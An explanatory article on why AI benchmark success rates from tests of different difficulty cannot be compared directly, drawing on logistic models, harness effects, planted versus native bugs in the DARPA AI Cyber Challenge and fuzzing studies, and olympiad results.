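# Comparing AI success rates across benchmarks of different difficulty

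## What a success rate measures and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for marking them, that researchers use to find out what an AI system can do. The main result is usually a success rate, which is the share of items the system solves under stated conditions. Benchmarks differ enormously in difficulty, and for many of them nobody has measured that difficulty on a scale shared with any other benchmark. A reader who sees 86% on one test and 3% on another therefore has no obvious way to compare the two results.

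DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, and the seven competing systems together found 54 (86%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them, and the other four systems settled none. In July 2025, Google DeepMind reported that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems (83%) at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

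The success rates on the planted flaws and the olympiad problems differ by three percentage points. A little algebra shows why this doesn't mean that the two tasks are about equally hard, or that the systems tested are about equally good.

### The score as an average over difficulty

The difficulty of an item, in the sense used here, is how capable a system must be to solve it half the time. Line up all possible items from easy to hard and call the position on that line z. A given system then has a success curve s(z), its chance of solving an item of difficulty z, which normally falls as z rises. The benchmark has a difficulty distribution, ν: so many of its items here, so many there. The score combines the two:

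S = ∫ s(z) dν(z)

A system's score is its chance of success at each level of difficulty, multiplied by the share of the benchmark's items at that level and summed over all levels. For a finite list of items, this is the ordinary average of the system's chances on each item. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) writes the score in this form and derives the difference between two systems on the same benchmark as D = ∫ Δ(z) dν(z), where Δ(z) is the gap between the two success curves at difficulty z. A published score therefore combines the system's success curve with ν, the distribution of difficulty set by whoever chose the questions.

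An invented example makes the consequences easier to see. Suppose that a system's chance on an item depends only on the gap between the system's ability θ and the item's difficulty b, along the S-shaped logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When a system's ability equals an item's difficulty, its chance of success is 50% by definition. Suppose a system of ability 0 takes three tests. All items have difficulty −2 on the easy test, 0 on the middle test and 4 on the hard test. Its developers then raise its ability to 1, and it takes the tests again.

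| Test | Difficulty of items | Score at ability 0 | Score at ability 1 | Gain in points | Log-odds, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 88% | 95% | 7 | 2, then 3 |
| Middle | 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 0, then 1 |
| Hard | 4 | 2% | 5% | 3 | −4, then −3 |

The improvement is the same in every row. Someone who had only the hard test results could report that the system had barely improved (by three percentage points) or that it had become more than two and a half times as good (from 1.8% to 4.7%, before rounding), and the arithmetic would be correct either way. On the easy test, the success rate hardly changes, while the failure rate drops from 12% to 5%.

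Percentage-point differences are misleading because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The last column corrects for this by using log-odds, or logits, which are the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. The log-odds are 0 for a score of 50%, about 2 for 88%, and about −4 for 2%. In this example, they equal θ − b, so one unit of ability adds one unit of log-odds on every test.

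This works cleanly only because all the items on each test are equally difficult, which isn't true of real benchmarks. On a mixed test with half its items at difficulty −2 and half at 4, the system scores 45% at ability 0 and 50% at ability 1. The same one-unit improvement now raises the score by only five points, or about 0.2 in log-odds. The stronger system's 50% on this test is also the same score the weaker system got on the middle test. Anyone who converts published percentages into log-odds and subtracts them is assuming that the items on each benchmark are all about equally hard.

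An improvement can be missing from a benchmark's results if no items fall in the range of difficulty where the system got better. Sun and colleagues consider a system that improves only within a certain band of difficulty. If that band is no wider than the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring items, then in the worst case no statistical test on the results can detect the improvement more often than it raises false alarms, however many times the testers repeat the run.

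### Why scores alone cannot fix ability or difficulty

Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty in the example gives the system an ability of 10 and the tests difficulties of 8, 10 and 14. The gaps between ability and difficulty don't change, so the scores are still 88%, 50% and 2%, as they would be with any other constant. A score of 88% on items of equal difficulty therefore shows only that θ − b is about 2. A weak system on trivial items and a superb system on very hard ones could both get that score.

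Within a single test this does no harm, because one can pick any zero and measure everything from there. It becomes a problem when two tests share neither items nor test-takers, because each test then has its own unknown constant. In the real figures given at the beginning, the systems in DARPA's contest found 54 flaws and missed 9, which is odds of six to one and log-odds of about 1.8. Astra's 3% is two conjectures out of 68, or log-odds of about −3.5. The difference is 5.3. If one system had produced both figures and the items within each set were about equally hard, this difference would estimate how much harder the conjectures are than the flaws. But a pooled group of seven systems produced the first figure and a single model produced the second a year later, so the 5.3 combines a difference in ability with a difference in difficulty, and nobody can separate the two using the scores.

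The size of the unit is as arbitrary as the zero. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and making the success curve half as steep leaves every score unchanged. So does stretching the difficulty line unevenly and redrawing the curve to match. The logistic shape is therefore a modelling choice, a reasonable one with a long history in educational testing, but the percentages don't require it.

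On an ordinal scale, only the order of values has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because second place may be a fraction of a second or a minute behind first. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, even though the zero is set by convention. As a measure of ability, a success rate on one test is ordinal. A higher rate indicates more ability, but a seven-point gain near the top represents a different amount of improvement from a seven-point gain in the middle. Log-odds form an interval scale if the logistic model holds and the items are about equally difficult, and both assumptions need to be checked.

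A success rate does not have this problem when it is used only as a count of tasks solved. A system that scores 60% has solved twice as many of the tasks as one that scores 30%. A firm that needs exactly those tasks done can compare the two systems by their success rates without a theory of difficulty.

### Averaging, ranking and reading off sizes

People who argue about whether scores are "comparable" treat three questions with separate answers as one: whether the scores can be averaged, whether they can be used to rank systems, and whether they show how far apart two systems are.

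If one system takes two benchmarks, the mean of its two scores is its expected success rate on a pooled test that draws half its items from each. You can't tell from the two scores whether that pooled test is useful. The mean of 86% on planted flaws and 3% on Erdős conjectures is 44.5%, but no one has any use for a test made half of each, and no single system took both benchmarks.

When systems attempt the same items under the same conditions, their ranking can stay the same across benchmarks even if the size of the lead changes. In the invented example, a system with more ability has a better chance on every item, so its expected success rate is higher on any benchmark. But if one system does better on easy items and another on hard ones, their success curves cross, and two tests can rank them differently without either test containing an error. Suppose system A solves 90% of easy items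 and 20% of hard ones, while system B solves 80% and 40%. On a test with four easy items for every hard one, A leads by 76% to 72%. On a test with equal numbers of each, B leads by 60% to 55%.

Sun and colleagues bound how much one system's lead over another can differ between a benchmark and the mix of difficulties a user cares about, the target mix. The mismatch between the two mixes is the average distance by which one would have to shift items along the difficulty line to turn one mix into the other. If L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the systems changes along that line, the two leads differ by at most L times the mismatch. When the lead on the target mix is larger than that, the benchmark ranks the systems in the same order. This is reassuring for large leads on benchmarks whose difficulty resembles the user's own work. However, applying the bound requires knowing the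 difficulty distribution, which a published score leaves out.

Reading sizes from the scores is the most demanding of the three. It requires a scale with equal units, which in turn requires a model of how success depends on difficulty. If the scores come from different tests, it also requires a way to link the tests.

Chance also affects every success rate. A system may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a benchmark contains only some of the items its makers could have written. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, would capture the true rate 95 times in 100. Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval from 44% to 97% for five successes out of six, and from 75% to 92% for 54 out of 63. These ranges are rough because the formula treats the items as independent random draws, which olympiad problems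 and planted flaws are not. The research organisation Epoch AI ran one open model with various prompts and sampling settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

These intervals are easy to misread near 0% and 100%. On a 68-item test, the size of FrontierMath Erdős, a system that solves 34 items has an interval from 38% to 62%, while one that solves two has an interval from about 1% to 10%. The second interval is much narrower in percentage points but nearly three times as wide in log-odds (2.6 units against 0.9). Two successes on a very hard test therefore give a fairly precise estimate of the success rate but a rather imprecise estimate of ability. More items would narrow both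 intervals but would not supply the missing difficulty scale.

### The same items under other conditions

Scores on the same items also change with the testing conditions, sometimes by more than the difference between one generation of models and the next.

A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched it in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and manages its context during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves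 the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. The gap is wider when both runs use the same high setting, with scores of 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scores 35.2% under the Standard harness and 96.7% under the adapter.

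OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model had to work out the game afresh each turn with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize has since adopted the distinction and now reports both kinds of score. The Standard harness compares models through one minimal interface, and the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

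Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a footnote saying that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% spread, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

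The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, so it is not a success rate in the sense used so far. A system that finishes a game in more actions scores lower than one that finishes it in fewer. Converting the 62.7% score to log-odds as if the system had won 627 games out of 1,000 would therefore be a mistake.

Smaller versions of the harness problem are common. Epoch AI reports that switching the software around the model changes results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real code, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that results from evaluations with the same name can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In the database of about 230,000 results that the article describes, model providers had disclosed important settings, such as temperature,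 which controls the randomness of a model's output, less than a quarter of the time. The "stated conditions" in the definition of a success rate therefore matter a lot, and they often go unreported.

The marking rule is one of those conditions. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab and collaborators describe in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), consists of 108 long computer chores, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and emails. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. Each task has a list of checkpoints, 27 on average, and the benchmark yields two scores from the same runs. If sᵢ is the share of the available credit that a system earns on task i, and N is the number of tasks, then the two formulas, as *RSIAgent* (2026) gives them, are:

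Partial = 100 × (sum of all sᵢ) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Claude Opus 4.8 got 20.6% on the binary score and 54.8% on the partial score. Neither score can be calculated from the other. A system that earned half the credit on every task would score 50% partial and 0% binary, while one that finished half the tasks and never started the rest would score 50% on both. In the published results, four of the tested configurations have partial scores between 48.9% and 49.5%, but their binary scores range from 13.0% to 18.5%. Two of the four are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each able to send several actions at a time. GPT-5.5 leads by only about half a point on the partial score, while Opus 4.7 leads by five points on the binary score. The trillion-parameter model in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) scores 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial, slightly above Opus 4.8 on the binary score and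 slightly below it on the partial score. With 108 tasks, the 0.6-point binary lead amounts to less than one task.

OpenAI's launch page for Astra reports a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. That is more comparable to Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% than to its 20.6% success rate, against which Astra looks three and a half times as good. Even the partial scores are only loosely comparable, because Opus 4.8 attempted the full set of tasks in the June release, while OpenAI used the August release and only the tasks that work without internet access, which *RSIAgent* counts as 82 of the 108. Claude Opus 5 is a better comparison. It scored 70.2% in the same OpenAI table, on the same offline tasks and also with partial credit.

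## Planted bugs compared with bugs nobody planted

DARPA could report that the systems in its final had found 86% of the flaws because its organisers had planted those flaws and kept a list. Ordinary software has no such list. If a tool finds 12 bugs in a web browser, nobody knows whether the browser had 15 or 15,000, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Planting bugs also makes marking easier, because the planters usually know which input triggers each bug and can tell two bugs apart even when both crash the program in the same way.

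Testers can instead use native bugs, which nobody planted and which somebody has already found and reported. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) describes two drawbacks. Public reports often lack the detail testers need to tell whether a tool has found the same bug, and a collection of bugs that past tools found may favour new tools that work in much the same way.

Whoever plants the bugs chooses where they go and what they look like, which determines how hard they are to find. A success rate on planted bugs therefore applies to native ones only if the two kinds are about equally hard to find.

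### How LAVA plants a bug

LAVA, a tool from 2016, plants bugs in C programs automatically. It runs the program on a sample input and traces where each input byte goes. It looks for bytes that affect few of the program's decisions, have gone through little computation, and are still available later in the run. Changing these bytes makes no difference to what the program does. LAVA then adds code that saves the bytes and, later in the same run, compares them with a fixed number. If they match, the program corrupts its own memory and crashes. LAVA tests the altered program to confirm that the right input triggers the bug and that ordinary inputs don't.

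In the basic version, the fixed number is four bytes long, so a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it. This makes the bugs very hard for some tools to find by trial and error. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Bundt and colleagues tried AFL, a popular fuzzer, on 861 planted bugs, and it found 15 (about 2%). When they gave it a list of the constants in each compiled program, which include LAVA's fixed numbers, it found 655 of the 861 (about 76%).

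Bundt and colleagues also extended LAVA so that a bug triggers only when three input values satisfy an equation such as xy − z = C, where the constant C differs for each bug. Several fuzzers simplified one of these equations by setting x and y to zero. This leaves z = −C, which is no harder to satisfy than LAVA's original comparison.

The fuzzer Angora found a bug in the network traffic analyser tcpdump in a median of about 100 seconds. QSYM, which works out mathematically what input a branch of the program needs, took a little over two hours to find the same bug. AFL took about three days, and found it only in the week-long runs. Measured by search time, the bug was more than 2,000 times as hard for AFL as for Angora, so a difficulty figure for it would mean little without the name of the tool.

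### Eight fuzzers and 83 years of processor time

The full study ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets and used just over 83 years of processor time. Sixteen targets came from Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding contest built on planted bugs, and four from LAVA-M, the best-known set of LAVA bugs. In most experiments, each fuzzer ran for 24 hours per target, and in the longest it ran for 28 days. Three of the five researchers had helped to create LAVA, so they had no obvious reason to want to show that its bugs were too easy.

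Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 planted bugs in the Rode0day targets, or 85%. Three of those targets also contained at least 50 publicly reported native bugs in total, and the fuzzers found none of them.

| Program | Planted bugs found | Known native bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump (network traffic analyser) | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |
| SQLite (database) | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| file (identifies file types) | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
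| Total | 155 of 204 | 0 of 50 |

If the native bugs in each program had been as easy to find as the planted ones, the fuzzers would have found about 22 in tcpdump, 8 in SQLite and all 4 in file. They found too few for the difference to be due to chance.

The researchers' setup explains part of this result. Most of the native bugs corrupt memory without crashing the program, so they show up only with a memory checker switched on. The researchers had left the checker off because LAVA's bugs cause a crash even without it. They also had inputs known to trigger 17 of the tcpdump bugs, and all 17 need command-line options that no run used. The faulty code for those bugs never ran, so no fuzzer could have found them. The zero for tcpdump is therefore poor evidence of how hard its bugs are to find.

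Two of the bugs in `file` are better evidence because detecting them doesn't require a memory checker. The fuzzers missed both but found all 72 planted bugs in the same program.

Bundt and colleagues attribute the difference to where the bugs are. They define a program's main path as the steps from one block of code to the next that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Of the 204 planted bugs in the three programs, 172 were at most one step away from this path, including all 72 in file. But a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions off the main path to reach either of the two native bugs in file.

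Fuzzers can miss a bug even after reaching almost all the code involved in triggering it. The inputs that trigger the four native bugs in `file` pass through 1,831 blocks of code, and the fuzzers had reached all but 13 of them. The conditions guarding those last blocks were evidently very hard to satisfy. In SQLite, by contrast, the fuzzers had not reached 34% of the relevant blocks.

LAVA's bugs are useful because some input is certain to trigger each one. To guarantee this, LAVA plants them along a run it has already recorded, in code that a known input reaches. This puts the bugs near the main path, so a fuzzer that starts from a similar input is already most of the way to them.

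One Rode0day target, a JPEG decoder, contained 97 planted bugs with no known triggering inputs. The bugs were at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached, and the fuzzers found one. Planted bugs can therefore be extremely hard to find, but some of these may be impossible to trigger, and any that are should be left out of the success rate. Leaving out this target raises the overall success rate on planted bugs from 85% to 94%.

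The native bugs in the study were also unusually hard to find. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing `file` continuously for years, so most of the easy bugs were probably already gone. New code would presumably contain easier ones. Bundt and colleagues also mention a later experiment in which much improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four bugs in `file`, though never more than one in a 24-hour trial.

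The tools did differ in how many planted bugs they found. QSYM found the most on 10 of the 16 Rode0day targets. This study can't show whether QSYM would also be the best at finding native bugs, because none of the eight fuzzers found any.

### The AI Cyber Challenge final

DARPA's final in August 2025 produced a success rate for planted bugs but only a count of the bugs nobody had planted. Seven automated systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Most combined fuzzers with language models that searched for bugs directly. Each system had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credit. To score for finding a bug, a system had to supply an input that triggered it.

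Andrew Carney, the contest's manager at DARPA, first reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems found 54 of the 70 planted bugs, or 77%. DARPA later corrected the number of planted bugs to 63, giving no reason beyond "further review". This raised the rate to 86%, although the systems had found no more bugs. *SoK*, a bug-by-bug analysis of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), also counts 63. It leaves out five of the 53 challenges, which didn't count towards the scores because they came without a test driver, the small program that feeds inputs into the code under test. Those five challenges would explain the difference if they contained seven planted bugs, but DARPA's correction doesn't mention them.

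DARPA also compares the 86% with 37% at the semifinal a year earlier and presents the rise as a sign of progress in the technology. The semifinal figure is 22 of 59 bugs. The final used different bugs, drawn from 28 code repositories instead of five, and the organisers had dropped the semifinal's tight restrictions on the computing environment. The systems may well have improved a great deal, but the two percentages can't show how much of the rise comes from better systems rather than the different test.

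No success rate can be calculated for native bugs, because nobody knows how many the programs contain. DARPA counts 18 that the systems found, and Zhang and colleagues count 25. Eight of the challenges had no planted bugs and existed only for finding native ones, so a system's work on them could not affect the 86%.

The organisers made most of the planted bugs by hand. They modelled these bugs on past flaws without copying any, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. A few of the 63 were in fact native bugs that the organisers came across while preparing the contest or took from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings.

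*AIxCC curl details*, a blog post by the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, describes the bugs planted in curl. In three of the six cases, the organisers added an invented network protocol and put a crude memory error in it. The developer thought the bugs "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them, though he had seen only part of the code and had looked little at the other projects.

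Yet all seven systems failed on two of curl's six planted bugs. According to Zhang and colleagues, triggering them involves encryption and similar transformations of the data, which language models tend to get wrong without tools. Such a bug may be easy to find if a developer only has to spot the mistake in the source, but hard if finding it also requires constructing an input that triggers it.

To roughly measure each bug's difficulty, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores per test driver. They made the task easier by using only the test drivers that lead to planted bugs, and they counted a bug as found if any of three runs found it. The last column of this table was calculated by subtraction.

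| Language | Planted bugs | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by the competing systems | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing, which nearly every team already used as a starting point, found 54% of the planted bugs. The organisers deliberately planted mostly easy bugs in Wireshark and shadowsocks, two C programs that contain 17 of the 63 bugs, to test how well the systems repaired bugs and recognised duplicates. The overall rate also depends on the mix of languages. Plain fuzzing found 75% of the C bugs and 17% of the Java bugs, so at the same rates it would have found 46% if there had been equal numbers of each.

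The 22 bugs that only the competing systems found are better evidence of what language models add. Some need an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF containing a form, which random changes to a file almost never produce. But 15 of the 22 were in challenges where the systems received a recent change to the code and had to look for bugs there. The changes that contained planted bugs were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while a whole program could have as many as 4.9 million lines. A success rate on these challenges is therefore weak evidence of how often the same systems would find such a bug with no hint about where to look.

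Some misses had causes other than the difficulty of the bug. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the contest. A planted bug in dav1d, a video decoder, shows up only with a particular error checker, and only one of the seven systems handled it. A similar problem hid native bugs from the fuzzers in Bundt and colleagues' study.

The 63 bugs are not independent either. Five of them repeat one mistake at different places in a single function of shadowsocks. In the Java library PDFBox, one planted bug makes the program hang, and the repeated hangs kept testers from reaching two others. The 75% to 92% confidence interval given earlier for the pooled result is therefore probably too narrow.

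### Two kinds of bug in the same circuit designs

In both DARPA's final and the fuzzing study, the planted and native bugs were in different places, so some of the difference in difficulty may come from the surrounding code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing the two kinds of bug in the same designs. The benchmark uses short descriptions of digital circuits in Verilog, a hardware design language. A language model reads the specification and one version of the circuit and has to judge, without running anything, whether the circuit is correct.

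For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real bug, and a mutant (a correct version with one small change, such as a swapped operator). Twelve models judged every version, giving 504 judgements on each kind of bug. The models missed the real bug 28 times (5.6%) and the mutant 9 times (1.8%).

The models' success rates were 94.4% on real bugs and 98.2% on mutants. The gap is 3.8 percentage points, or about 1.2 in log-odds, which is more than the effect of a whole unit of ability in the first section's invented example. It remains without Llama 3.3 70B, the least accurate model, which accounts for 9 of the 28 missed real bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. The other eleven models missed 19 real bugs and 5 mutants in 462 judgements of each type.

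However, several models judged the same bugs, so the 504 judgements are weaker evidence than judgements of 504 different bugs would be. If one design contains an especially subtle fault, several models may miss it for the same reason. The mutants also weren't easier for every model. GPT-4.1 missed one mutant and one real bug, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed a mutant but none of the real bugs.

Some mutants are about as hard as real bugs. In a slightly larger set of 50 designs, the models missed the bug in 6 of 120 judgements (5%) on mutants that swap the two outcomes of a conditional expression, close to the 5.6% for real bugs. They never missed the bug in 132 judgements on mutants that swap logical operators. A benchmark maker could therefore raise or lower the success rate by choosing different kinds of mutant.

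In the 42-design comparison, the bugs that Mahmud calls real are all mistakes that language models made when trying to write the circuit, not mistakes by human programmers. Mahmud suggests that such bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas a mutant changes a single visible symbol. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it or show whether human mistakes would be harder or easier to spot.

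With native bugs, testers may also be wrong about whether a bug exists. Mahmud's original set had 120 designs, and in six of them the supposedly buggy circuit worked correctly and failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that the models had apparently missed. Mahmud removed the six designs before making the comparison.

A success rate on bugs also leaves out false alarms. On the main set of 114 designs, GPT-4.1 missed only two bugs, but it rejected 67 of the 114 correct circuits. A reviewer that called every circuit buggy would find every bug, planted or native, and be useless. A model can also flag a buggy circuit for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy circuits but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

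### Estimating how many bugs remain

Software engineers have long hoped to use planted bugs to work out how many native ones a program contains. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills proposed a simple way to do it, known as error seeding:

native bugs present ≈ native bugs found × planted bugs present / planted bugs found

Suppose testers plant 100 bugs in a program, and a search finds 80 of them along with 40 native bugs, which nobody planted. If the search also found 80% of the native bugs, the program originally had 50 of those, and 10 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by releasing marked fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

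For the three programs in which Bundt and colleagues knew of native bugs, the formula gives an estimate of 0 × 204 / 155 = 0 native bugs, but there were at least 50. The estimate is wrong because the method assumes that a search finds the same share of planted and native bugs, and this search found 76% of the planted bugs and none of the known native ones.

If a search finds a share p of the planted bugs and a share q of the native ones, the estimated number of native bugs is about q/p times the true number. When native bugs are harder to find than planted ones, the estimate is too low. Correcting it requires knowing q, which can't be calculated without the number of native bugs, the quantity the method is meant to estimate.

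Mahmud's figures show how the error can stay hidden. If we count each of the 504 judgements on real bugs as a separate native bug, the models found 476 of them. The formula estimates a total of 476 × 504 / 495, or about 485, which is only 4% too low. But anyone deciding whether to release a product cares about the bugs not yet found, and the formula estimates that 9 remain, when the true number is 28.

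DARPA counted 18 native bugs found in its final, which gives an estimated total of 18 × 63 / 54 = 21. That would leave three native bugs undiscovered in the 54 million lines of code that the systems analysed. However, Zhang and colleagues counted 25 native bugs that the systems found, which is already more than the estimated total. Using 25 in the formula gives 29, but there is no independent count of the native bugs to check that against.

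## Competition problems and the human contestants who set the scale

DARPA's organisers knew where they had planted their bugs, but they had no record of how many programmers could have found each one. Contests provide that kind of record, because hundreds of people attempt the same new problems on the same day under the same rules, and the organisers publish the marks. Readers can then count how many contestants solved each problem to see how hard it was, at least for those people.

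The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and write full proofs worth up to seven points each. Coordinators settle the marks. According to vEnhance, the blog of a coordinator at the 2024 and 2025 contests, coordinators first try the problem themselves and usually have to draft the marking scheme before seeing any student's paper.

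New problems matter because models train on old ones. If a model has memorized the answer to a problem, the problem looks easy even if few people solved it. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on contests as soon as the problems come out, found strong signs that models had trained on questions from AIME 2024, an American math competition.

The time limit constrains a machine less than a student, because a machine can use many chips at once. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's official entry at the 2026 olympiad, which generated hundreds of candidate proofs per problem, criticised them and rewrote the best. The entry kept to the students' time limit, but the whole run used about 4,800 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

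### The 2025 olympiad, problem by problem

Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO by solving five of the six problems. The IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's score, as the newspaper Dawn (2025) reported. Former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A third system, which the company Harmonic describes in *Aristotle* (2025), solved the same five problems with proofs that a computer could check, after people had translated the problem statements into a formal language by hand.

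The next table compares those results with two measures of how hard the problems are for humans. The first is the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), on which the US team's coach, Evan Chen, uses his judgement to rate problems from 5 to 50. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives his ratings. The second is the share of available points won by the 18 members of three national teams, calculated from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) and the IMO's pages for Ireland and South Africa.

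| Problem | Field | MOHS rating | Points won by the 18 students | The three AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 94% | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 79% | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 30% | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 89% | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 56% | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 2% | Missed |

These students were stronger than the field, winning 58% of the available points against 44% for the 630 contestants in IMO's *Results*, so the order of the problems is more trustworthy than the exact shares. For problem 6, TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reports second-hand that, among all contestants, 569 scored zero and six solved it completely.

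The one problem the AI systems missed was also the hardest for the human contestants, but this is weak evidence that human difficulty predicts AI failure, because a miss on a random problem would land on the hardest of the six one time in six. The evidence is a little stronger because three systems missed the same problem, but they learned from much the same mathematics, so their failures aren't independent.

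The exam's problems were also badly spaced for measuring how good the systems were. None was rated between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale, a gap that can hide an improvement. Google's earlier system AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, so, as Epoch AI points out, the 2025 results couldn't show whether the newer language models had caught up with it.

Weaker models are more informative here because they failed more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in *MathArena*'s tests of the models publicly available at the time. Given four attempts, it solved problem 3, on which the 18 students earned 30% of the points. None of these models solved problem 1, on which the students earned 94%.

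Epoch AI has a plausible explanation. Problem 1 asks about lines that cover a triangle of points, and a person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Even the gold-level models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove that step. Problem 3 can be solved by substituting obvious values and working out the consequences, which language models already did well.

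Model success rates seem to follow human difficulty ratings more closely over a wider range of difficulty. Epoch AI grouped 2025 problems from the IMO and two American contests by human difficulty on a ten-point scale. Models available that year solved more than 95% of problems up to level 5. GPT-5 solved 69% at level 6, and no model solved either of the two problems at level 9. Human ratings were therefore a good guide to which large group of problems a model would fail, but they didn't reliably predict which of two problems a level or so apart would be harder for it.

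Word puzzles show a similar pattern outside mathematics. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test built on Dutch puzzles, groups its items by how many of three human judgements were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 18% of the items where all three judgements were wrong and 47% of those where all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items where all three were wrong, and a manual inspection of those items found no single reason for the human errors.

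A model's score also depends on the system built around it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran three public models in a loop of checking and rewriting. Each model solved five of the six problems this way, compared with baseline scores of 21% to 38% from picking the best of 32 attempts.

### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Huawei used its Celia system, and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social app RedNote, used a model called dots-note-3.0. Xiaohongshu says that its score came from the IMO's official judging process, and Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless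 score at maths Olympiad*, calls it the first perfect score by an AI model. Both claims reached the press as company announcements. Seven of the 666 human contestants (about 1%) also scored 42.

A proof's score can depend on who marks it, because a wrong proof can look right. IMO graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 points, with full marks on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and one point each on 3 and 6. The system's own checker and a separate jury of models that NVIDIA used after the contest both estimated about 32. Both gave credit on problems 3 and 6 that the human graders did not give, and Moshkov and colleagues suspect that model-based checkers share a blind spot.

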